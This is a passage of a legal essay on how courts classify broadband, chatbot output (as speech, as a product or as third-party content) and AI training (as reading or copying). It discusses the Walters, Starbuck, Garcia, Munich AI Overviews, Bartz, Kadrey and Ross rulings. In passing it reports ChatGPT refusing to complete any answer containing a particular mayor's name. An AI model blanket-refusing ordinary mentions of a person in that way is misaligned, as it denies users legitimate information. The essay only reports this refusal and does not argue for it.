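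Thomas did not need to show that the car was the better comparison, because under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority held that "offer" was ambiguous and that the FCC had made a reasonable choice. It also held that an agency could depart from a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC did not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's 2000 decision that cable companies did provide a telecommunications service. Scalia objected that this let officials in effect reverse judges.

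### Four orders

The classification became more important when the FCC took up net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block or slow down some websites or favour others for payment. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. The FCC then had to classify broadband as a service like a telephone line or give up the policy.

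| FCC order | President | Broadband is | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | Bush | An information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Obama | A telecommunications service | D.C. appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 (released in January 2018) | Trump | An information service | D.C. appeals court upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Biden | A telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

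Broadband worked much the same in 2017 as in 2015, but the FCC's new commissioners chose the classification that permitted the policy they preferred. The choice did not follow party lines at first. The Benton Institute's *President Obama and Justice Scalia, United on Broadband as a Utility* points out that Obama's position was close to that of Scalia, a conservative. When the FCC again treated broadband like telephone service in 2024, it declined to apply most telephone regulation, including price controls.

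In 2017 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in a dissent that net neutrality rules violated internet providers' First Amendment rights. He compared the providers to cable television companies, which choose their channels. Two colleagues replied that the rules applied only to providers that promised customers access to the whole internet, and that such providers were not editing anything. That reply is convincing for ordinary broadband, but it would not justify imposing the rules on a provider that openly sold access to only a selection of sites.

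### The Sixth Circuit's reading

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies by overruling *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. Industry groups had challenged the 2024 order in several courts, and the case went to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Richard Griffin's opinion in *In re MCP No. 185* (January 2, 2025) held that *Brand X* did not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court had approved only the 2002 ruling. He therefore interpreted the statute afresh.

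Griffin relied on the phrase "offering of a capability". He reasoned that a provider need not process information itself, as long as it gives customers the ability to retrieve information that others have stored. Because broadband lets a customer retrieve a film from Netflix or a post from Facebook, he concluded that it is an information service. The FCC replied that Netflix and Facebook provide the information service and the broadband company only carries it.

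The FCC also argued that Griffin's reading would turn telephone service into an information service, because a caller can get information from a friend. Griffin answered that "information" in the statute means something recorded, such as text or stored sound, whereas two people on the telephone create their words as they speak. This distinction works for conversations but fits poorly with the recordings in *Sable*, where callers retrieved stored sound over a telephone line. The natural answer is that the company behind the recording supplied the information and the telephone company only carried it, which is what the FCC had said about Netflix and broadband.

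Griffin's evidence from history is better. Congress had borrowed a distinction the FCC was already using, and within two years of the Act the FCC had put internet access on the information side. Griffin also found support in Section 230, which defines an interactive computer service as including an information service "that provides access to the Internet". In the same section, Congress said it wanted to keep the internet free of regulation. Jeffrey Sutton, chief judge of the same court, had calculated earlier in the case that the FCC's opposite reading had been in force for only three of the previous 28 years.

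The outcome for mobile broadband depended on a different provision, under which a mobile company is a common carrier if its service connects with "the public switched network". Relying partly on the word "the", Griffin took this phrase to mean the telephone system with its ten-digit numbers, and rejected the FCC's attempt to add internet addresses to the definition.

### Who could change the answer

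*Reno* lasted because it interpreted the Constitution. Congress passed a narrower law the next year, but courts blocked it under the same test, which only a majority of the justices could relax. The classification of broadband, by contrast, rested on a statute that the Supreme Court found ambiguous in *Brand X*, so the Court left the choice to the FCC. Each new majority of commissioners could switch to the other comparison, and judges applying *Chevron* would accept either one.

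That flexibility had some value because it let the FCC respond to changes in the business, such as cable companies selling the line and internet access together. But it also meant that companies could not rely on any rule for longer than a presidential term or two. Thomas himself lost faith in the arrangement, writing in 2020 that *Brand X* appeared to conflict with the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act.

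Without deference, a future FCC that wanted to restore net neutrality would have to persuade judges that the telephone comparison is the best reading of the statute, not just a reasonable one. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning binds only the courts in its four states, so another appeals court might still accept that argument. But the groups that defended the 2024 order announced in August 2025 that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court. According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

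The classification may therefore be getting locked in, as Section 230 has been since 1997. Griffin interpreted the words as they were understood when Congress adopted them, and in the late 1990s more than 90 percent of online households used dial-up. Fixing a definition at its date of enactment keeps the rule in place however the technology changes, and Congress has not passed a net neutrality law despite two decades of argument.

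States have more room than the FCC to regulate broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its law, reasoning that if the FCC cannot regulate broadband as a common carrier service, it cannot stop a state from doing so.

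## AI output as speech, product or someone else's content

Prodigy, Meta and the broadband companies all handled words that other people had written. A chatbot is harder to compare with anything because it generates new text. Its developer trains a large language model on an enormous amount of text, and the model uses patterns in that text to build each answer a word or so at a time. An answer can therefore contain a falsehood that nobody had written before, which engineers call a hallucination.

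Suppose a woman's lips swell after she eats a roll from the bakery that a forum user falsely accused of putting sawdust in its bread. She asks a chatbot why, and it answers that the city fined the baker last year for using sawdust and that the swelling will go down overnight without treatment. Both statements are false, and neither appears on any web page. The woman is allergic to sesame and waits until morning, by which time she needs intensive care. She has also sent the answer to her neighbours, who stop buying the baker's bread.

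People have sued over both kinds of harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI-written summary in Google's search results. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the summary wrongly reported that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River.

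### One answer under four framings

A defendant can ask a judge to dismiss a suit before either side has seen the other's evidence. If the judge refuses, the parties go through discovery, in which they hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find against the defendant. Early dismissal, which defenders of Section 230 value highly, spares a company most of the cost of a lawsuit.

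| The answer is | Who bears the loss | What a claimant must prove | Where the case probably ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party content under Section 230 | The woman and the baker | That the company helped to create the answer | Dismissal at the start |
| The company's own speech | The company pays the baker, but probably not the woman | For the baker, a false statement of fact, a reader, carelessness and usually harm | Her claim at the start, his at summary judgment or trial |
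| Part of a defective product | The company pays the woman, but not the baker | A defect that caused physical injury | Trial or settlement |
| The result of a tool the user operated | The woman, who may also owe the baker for repeating the accusation | For the baker, that she was careless in passing it on | Summary judgment for the company, once a judge has seen its warnings |

The speech framing is bad for the woman's case because American courts rarely hold publishers liable for bad advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails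 to produce the result it was designed for might be one too. A chatbot is software, but the woman relied on it much as the mushroom hunters relied on their book.

Under the product framing, the baker has the harder case, because product liability traditionally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for lost reputation. The tool framing treats the company like the maker of a word processor, whom nobody would sue over a libel that a customer typed. That comparison fits a user who asks for a paragraph accusing the baker of fraud, but it fits the woman poorly, since she asked about her lips and the accusation came from the model. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool in August 2026, but only to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers.

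### Whose information it is

Since Section 230 covers only information from "another" provider, the dispute is about who created the sentence on sawdust.

The best precedent for immunity is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found an excerpt with the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. Google's software had cut the text so that two unrelated cases listed on the same page seemed to belong together. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his suit. An AI summary could be seen as a longer excerpt, with more cutting and joining. The statute's wording also helps the case for immunity, because the services it covers include makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganize it.

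Wilkinson's practical argument in *Zeran* also applies here. If a company risks a lawsuit every time a chatbot mentions a real person, the easiest precaution is to stop the chatbot from mentioning people. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) includes among the early disputes the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Late in 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not complete an answer containing his name.

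On the other side, every word in O'Kroley's excerpt came from someone else's page, whereas nobody had written that the baker was fined. Under the material contribution test from Roommates.com, the model did more than contribute, because it supplied the whole accusation. The definition that mentions digesting content determines which companies count as services, but a service can still be the author of some of its content.

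Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, both told the *Washington Post* in March 2023 that it does not protect what a program like ChatGPT generates. Their view in 2023 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, but it is consistent with the text they wrote. At the *Gonzalez* hearing that February, Justice Neil Gorsuch had similarly supposed that AI-generated poetry and polemics go beyond choosing or digesting content. In *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026), Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI and libel since 2023, also discusses why Section 230 offers no protection.

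The case against Section 230 immunity is much stronger when a chatbot invents a claim than when it repeats one. If it accurately summarizes a customer's false review of a bakery, the accusation comes from another person, and a judge might reasonably apply the immunity even though the wording is new. Many answers will fall in between because they combine claims from web pages with claims from the model.

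No American court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI output. The main defendants so far have not raised it, perhaps because it would have weakened their other arguments. A company that wants the First Amendment to protect an answer as its own expression can hardly also argue that the answer is someone else's information. Social media companies can make both claims because their users write the posts. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December.

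### Two libel suits

*Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia, was the first American libel suit over a chatbot to reach judgment. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. The summary described it as a suit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who had links to the group, soon found that the summary was wrong and did not publish it.

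Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons, and then granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, on three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and Riehl had the means to check.
- Walters had not shown fault. He argued that OpenAI knew its model invented things and marketed it as a research tool anyway, but he had no evidence that anyone there had reason to expect this particular falsehood.
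- Walters had lost nothing, as the only reader had not believed it.

The ground about fault matters most for later cases. If knowing that a model sometimes errs is enough, a company is at fault for every false answer it produces. If the company must have known about the specific falsehood, it is never liable the first time its model produces one, because none of its employees reads an answer before the user does. The ground about the reader applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A newspaper can't escape liability for libel by printing a notice that some of its stories may be wrong, and OpenAI's warnings carried so much weight partly because Riehl, unlike the baker's customers, was unusually well placed to doubt the output.

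Robby Starbuck's case is stronger than Walters's on its weakest point, because Starbuck had complained to the company before suing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that Starbuck settled a suit against Meta over its chatbot. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) recounts his allegations. In December 2023, he posted about false statements from Google's chatbot Bard and tagged the company's chief executive. A Google employee tried to help him, then wrote that she had failed and resigned. He sent Google written notices in July and August 2025. Between August 14 and October 17, he says, Google's AI produced 22 more false statements, including that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg.

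On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google. Both sides accepted for the moment that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams thought his notices might have reached those people and that they might have done nothing. She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after discovery, with evidence about the warnings and the reader, while she had no evidence about Google's warnings.

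Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, while federal courts ask whether it is plausible. The lower standard explains the oddest part of Adams's opinion, which is that she let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's own statements. Based on those statements, he alleges that false claims about him reached 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately engineered its AI to damage people its executives dislike. Google objected that he could not rely on the chatbot while also accusing it of making things up. Adams replied that she could not assume at this stage that it was never right, and that it might be able to examine its own programming. This treats the chatbot somewhat like an employee who has seen the files. A language model normally has no access to records of other people's conversations, so the figure is about as reliable as the chatbot's accusations.

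The opinion decides very little about framing. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams wrote that she took no position on that. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents.

If Starbuck wins because of his notices, the result will resemble the old rule for bookshops, which Section 230 prevented people like Zeran from using. That would be a sensible compromise between liability for every error and liability for none, though it is harder to apply to a model than to a forum. A moderator can delete a post, but a model may repeat the accusation in other words to the next user, so the company would need a filter that recognizes the accusation however it is worded.

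Contracts can end a court case before a judge reaches these questions. Browning's list includes Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. In 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent his claim to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of use. The woman in the example may well have agreed to similar terms, but the baker never did.

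### Google's own words in Munich

A German court has gone furthest in treating generated text as the company's own speech. Two Munich publishing businesses objected to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. When a user typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google suggested adding the word for "scam". The overview then began with "yes" and described subscription traps, demands for money already paid and frequent changes of name. The model had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The source it listed first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

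The publishers complained on February 2, 2026. Google answered that it could not handle complaints sent to the email address they had used and referred them to an online form. On February 10 a search still produced a similar text. LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, granted most of the injunction they wanted on May 28, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes the harm himself, and an indirect one, who only contributes to what someone else does. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, explains that courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court reasoned that nobody can check the whole web and that people cannot use the internet without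 search.

The Munich judges found neither reason convincing for AI Overviews. Google cannot investigate every website, but it can compare its own summary with the pages behind it, and people can find what they need from the links alone. The judges concluded that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google could not use the protection that European law gives to companies that host other people's content. Google argued that readers could check the links, but the judges compared them to people who read only front-page headlines, whom German courts already protect when a headline is false on its own.

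The publishers' best argument was that if Google was not responsible, nobody was. They could not sue the websites, because none of the websites had made the accusation. The baker would face the same problem under Section 230. In Zeran's case there was an author, though Zeran never found him.

The ruling is less severe than "own speech" suggests to an American lawyer. The publishers did not have to prove fault, but they received only an order, not damages. The judges also held that Google would have breached even a duty that began only with a complaint. By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and expressly warned readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company, which suggests that at least some errors can be corrected. Google said it would appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

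Days later, on June 1, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for the search engine in a perfume company's suit over AI-generated text about imitations of its scents. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that users understand such texts as summaries of other websites and that the operator merely supplies the technical framework. The firm prefers this approach because search engines have always processed information automatically and might remove too much if they were liable for every answer.

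The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the judges had to decide whether the text was the operator's own advertising. In the Munich case, the accusation had no source on the web. Courts could follow both rulings by treating a summary as third-party information when it reflects its sources and as the company's statement when it does not.

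A tribunal in British Columbia had already reached a similar result in a much smaller dispute. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt the wrong rules for bereavement fares in 2022, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

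### *Garcia* and the First Amendment

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where chatbots play fictional characters. His favourite was based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she alleged had helped develop the technology. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, her claims included strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

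Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit under the First Amendment. Courts had for decades rejected suits that blamed a suicide on a song or a role-playing game, and according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that they had consistently dismissed such suits at the outset. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech.

Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted, according to MTSU's Free Speech Center, that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted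 emotional distress.

Conway allowed the product claims so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it, though commentators often summarize the ruling as holding that a chatbot is a product and not speech. Judges have drawn a similar line in the suits over social media design. The distinction works for some of Garcia's complaints, such as the lack of age checks, but less well for what the characters wrote to the boy, which is both the app's main function and its expression.

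The ruling quickly drew two objections. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found the section on speech strange, partly because Conway let the defendants invoke listeners' rights while the defendants' own role remained unclear. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called Conway's doubt about whether output is speech unfortunate, because she put the burden on the company to explain why it is, though judges do not usually ask why words are speech.

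The argument for protection does not require a machine to have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on the rights of readers when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication and finding information. If the First Amendment did not cover AI output at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. Developers also choose what their models should and should not write, and these choices resemble the editorial choices that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody*.

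The argument against protecting AI output as speech is that nobody chose the particular sentence. Justice Barrett wondered in *Moody* whether a person has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave it to an AI to decide which posts are hateful. The Munich judges reasoned similarly about AI-generated opinions, which they regarded as the result of an algorithm and not anyone's conviction. They thought offering AI search was mainly a business activity.

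The example of the governor is a very good reason to protect chatbot output from censorship, but that protection doesn't mean the woman or the baker must lose, just as protecting newspapers doesn't mean that the people they libel must lose. Whether the chatbot's answer is speech matters more to the woman than to the baker, because a judge who thinks it is speech is likely to follow the mushroom case.

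FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that the defendants could not automatically appeal Conway's ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The order binds no other court, but it gave the families leverage because the next step would have been discovery. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Later claimants will have to seek payment alongside its other creditors, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may have been the more valuable part of her order.

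### Products by statute

Legislators can use a definition to settle what Conway left open. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines "product" to include software, and its preamble names AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A claimant must prove that a defect caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. A judge may presume the defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

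Even so, the woman might lose. Under the preamble, information is not "to be considered a product", so the directive does not cover the content of an e-book. The EU's highest court had already ruled in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot maker could compare the chatbot's answer to that column. The woman could reply that the newspaper printed one wrong sentence, while the chatbot is a machine for giving answers and did not work properly. Her argument seems stronger, but the directive does not settle the question. The baker would need national law like the law the Munich court applied, because the directive covers death, injury (including recognized psychological harm), damaged property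 and lost data, but not harm to reputation.

In the United States, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. Its definition of harm includes reputational injury, so the baker could sue under it too. Like other pending bills, it lapses unless it passes before this Congress ends. By using the word "product", the senators would leave judges to fill in many details from existing product law, much as Cox and Wyden left them to interpret "publisher" using libel law.

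California took a narrower approach that does not depend on comparing AI to something else. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that its system was not defective, or that the woman should have called a doctor.

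## AI training as reading or copying

The suits by Megan Garcia, Robby Starbuck and Mark Walters concerned what chatbots told people, while authors, musicians and photographers have sued AI companies for copying their work to train models. Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their books, but not over who reads them or what readers learn from them. So it matters whether training is more like reading or copying.

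### What happens to a text

Suppose the baker has also written a cookbook, and an AI company wants to train a language model on it. The company first needs a digital copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the steps Anthropic took next. Anthropic copied each chosen book into a training set, then made a cleaned copy without page numbers and headers. It converted that copy into tokens, which are short runs of characters written as numbers. During training it copied the tokens again, so many times that it thought it impractical even to estimate a total.

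In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Vince Chhabria explained that training is a guessing exercise. Software removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model according to whether the guess was right, repeating this billions or trillions of times. The adjustments change the model's weights, the numbers that determine which word comes next. The finished model is a very large file of these weights. A cookbook used in training has only slightly changed numbers that millions of other texts also changed, and the file contains no cookbook that anyone could open.

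The model can still recite some of its training text, especially text that was repeated many times. Meta trained one version of its Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 for each of its 70 billion weights, so the model cannot hold all of them word for word. But in 2025, researchers including Lemley found that it held about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13 percent. People quote Harry Potter all over the web, which probably explains much of the gap. A model has therefore probably learned from the baker's cookbook how recipes are laid out, but memorized very few of its sentences.

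### Reader, collage and archive

The usual terms for AI training favor one side of the dispute or the other. Engineers say that a model "learns" and "memorizes", which suggests a student, while people who sue AI companies prefer to say that it "stores" and "compresses".

Three artists called the image generator Stable Diffusion a collage tool when they sued its maker in January 2023. Compression is a better description, because the generator has no pictures to cut up when it runs, and a JPEG file also replaces a picture with numbers from which a computer rebuilds something close to the original. The company's chief executive had boasted of compressing 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. That ratio, 50,000 to one, is far beyond ordinary compression, so the boast cannot have been true of most of the images. It still helped the artists when a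 federal judge in California let their copyright claims proceed in 2024.

Comparing AI training to reading leaves out a legal difference. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object from which someone can perceive the work, directly or with the help of a machine. A person's memory is not a copy, so a reader never needs a defence, but an AI company does because it makes ordinary copies of works before the model exists.

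In the United States that defence is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. The defence is easier to win if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose.

### Schoolchildren in *Bartz*

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge Alsup, who had also handled X's suit against Bright Data, ruled on June 23, 2025, that training on the books was fair use.

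The authors themselves had compared training Claude on their books to using the books to teach a person to read and write, and argued that they should therefore be able to refuse this use. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. Everyone reads and then writes, he reasoned, and it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own work. He described Anthropic's models as training on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer".

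Alsup also assumed, for the sake of argument, that each model held compressed copies and could have recited books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and the public, which he compared to Google Books showing searchers only snippets. A company that publishes its model weights, as Meta does, cannot rely on such a filter, so the compressed-copy argument could matter much more against it.

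The reader comparison mattered most on the fourth fair use factor. The plaintiffs predicted that Claude would produce a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed that it would, but replied that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He wrote that copyright does not protect authors against competition. Without the schoolchildren comparison, his conclusion would have rested on that principle and one precedent on video games, both of which were open to challenge.

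Alsup did not let the comparison excuse the piracy. A reader may have to pay to get a book, and Anthropic had kept its pirated copies as a permanent library, including books it had decided not to use for training. He sent the piracy claim to trial, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle it for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

### Chhabria's answer

Chhabria, who sits in the same federal district, decided *Kadrey* two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors, including Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training Llama on books it took from pirate sites. He ruled for Meta but criticized Alsup's reasoning. Teaching children to write, he wrote, is "not remotely like" building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He called the comparison an "inapt analogy" that did not justify disregarding the most important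 factor.

Chhabria also addressed the reader comparison under the first factor, where it was used to support the plaintiffs. A group of law professors argued that if a model reads a book as a person does, Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose, and the use was not transformative. Chhabria disagreed, first because a person does not read by guessing missing words trillions of times, and second because a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, whereas Meta was building a tool that anyone could use to write.

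Dropping the classroom comparison therefore helped Meta on the purpose of the use but hurt it on the effect on the market. Llama's ability to produce writing on a huge scale made the copying transformative, but it also made a flood of competing books plausible. I think this is the more careful treatment, because Chhabria considered what the model does for each question instead of carrying over a conclusion from the classroom.

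Chhabria then set out a theory of market dilution, in which readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but machine-written mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to continue. He thought this theory would often defeat fair use. The thirteen authors lost because they had barely argued it and had no evidence that Llama could write whole books, that such books competed with theirs, or that training on copyrighted books increased that competition. Meta's expert found no effect on sales. The authors' other arguments also failed. Even with prompts designed to extract training data, neither side's expert got Llama to reproduce more than about 50 tokens in a row from any of their books, and Chhabria held that the authors were not entitled to the market for training licences.

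The usual opponents in copyright debates disagree about the dilution theory. Copyright Alliance represents copyright owners, and its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* called the schoolchildren comparison "absurd", given the speed and scale of generative AI. *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), from Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, replied to Chhabria that AI so far tends to enhance human work rather than replace it.

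The legal question is whether competition counts as harm when the competing book copies nothing. A novelist cannot sue a rival who read her books and then wrote better ones in the same genre. Chhabria answered that a model competes better because the company copied writers' expression to build it. In the video game cases that Alsup had relied on, the copiers only wanted to find out how a console worked. That distinction is real, but the rival novelist may also compete better because she learned from another writer's expression. Unlike Meta, she made no copies, and her output is limited by how fast she can write.

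### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training considered a simpler system, a search engine from Ross Intelligence that let lawyers ask questions in plain English. Ross's main competitor was Thomson Reuters's Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. A contractor used thousands of headnotes to write roughly 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each memo paired a legal question with passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

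In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters, revising his own 2023 opinion. He wrote that he came to see why a headnote is original once he likened its editor to a sculptor, who makes a statue by choosing what to cut from the marble. He also warned that "only non-generative AI is before me today" (quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz).

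On appeal, Ross compared its AI to a reader. Its lawyer told the judges in June 2026 that Ross had taught a machine to think like a lawyer, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) rejected that argument for the Third Circuit on September 29 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, writing that Ross's framing made the case seem to concern the future of legal AI, but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to replace Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched.

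She distinguished Ross's system from generative AI in her account of the facts. It "would not create any new expression" and could only return passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expect the reasoning to be tested in the pending AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) takes the copyright owners' side in the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

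He has a point, because the distinction concerns a system's output, not its training. If learning from a text were a sufficient defense, it would have protected Ross as well as Anthropic. A chatbot that answers legal questions in its own words might also take more customers from Westlaw than Ross did. But a general chatbot is a much less obvious substitute for a novel than one legal search engine is for another, and most authors would still need the evidence of market harm that was missing in *Kadrey*.

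Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) disputes the ruling on a different ground, the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. There may well be very few ways to state a legal rule in one sentence. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross asked the full court in November to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

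### Copies inside the model

None of the three American rulings depended on whether the model contains a copy. In November 2025 a German court and an English court had to decide that question, and they gave opposite answers a week apart.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. On November 11 the regional court in Munich held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights. The court reasoned that storing them only as probabilities still counted as reproduction, because under European law a reproduction can take any form as long as people can perceive the work with technical help. German law allows copying in order to analyse texts for information, but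 the court held that this does not cover keeping whole lyrics in a model. The ruling was open to appeal.

Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself. On November 4 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that a model that has never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs is not a copy of them, even if a company made infringing copies to train it. She allowed Getty to appeal on this point. Getty won a narrow trademark claim because early versions of the generator sometimes produced its watermark.

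The two results are easier to reconcile than the two descriptions. The nine famous lyrics appear on many web pages and Getty's watermark appears on many photographs, and a model can reproduce both. A model is less likely to reproduce a single photograph among billions, as with *Sandman Slim*. Whether a model contains a copy therefore depends on the work, and calling the whole model a "reader" or an "archive" doesn't settle it.

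### Who has to follow these rulings

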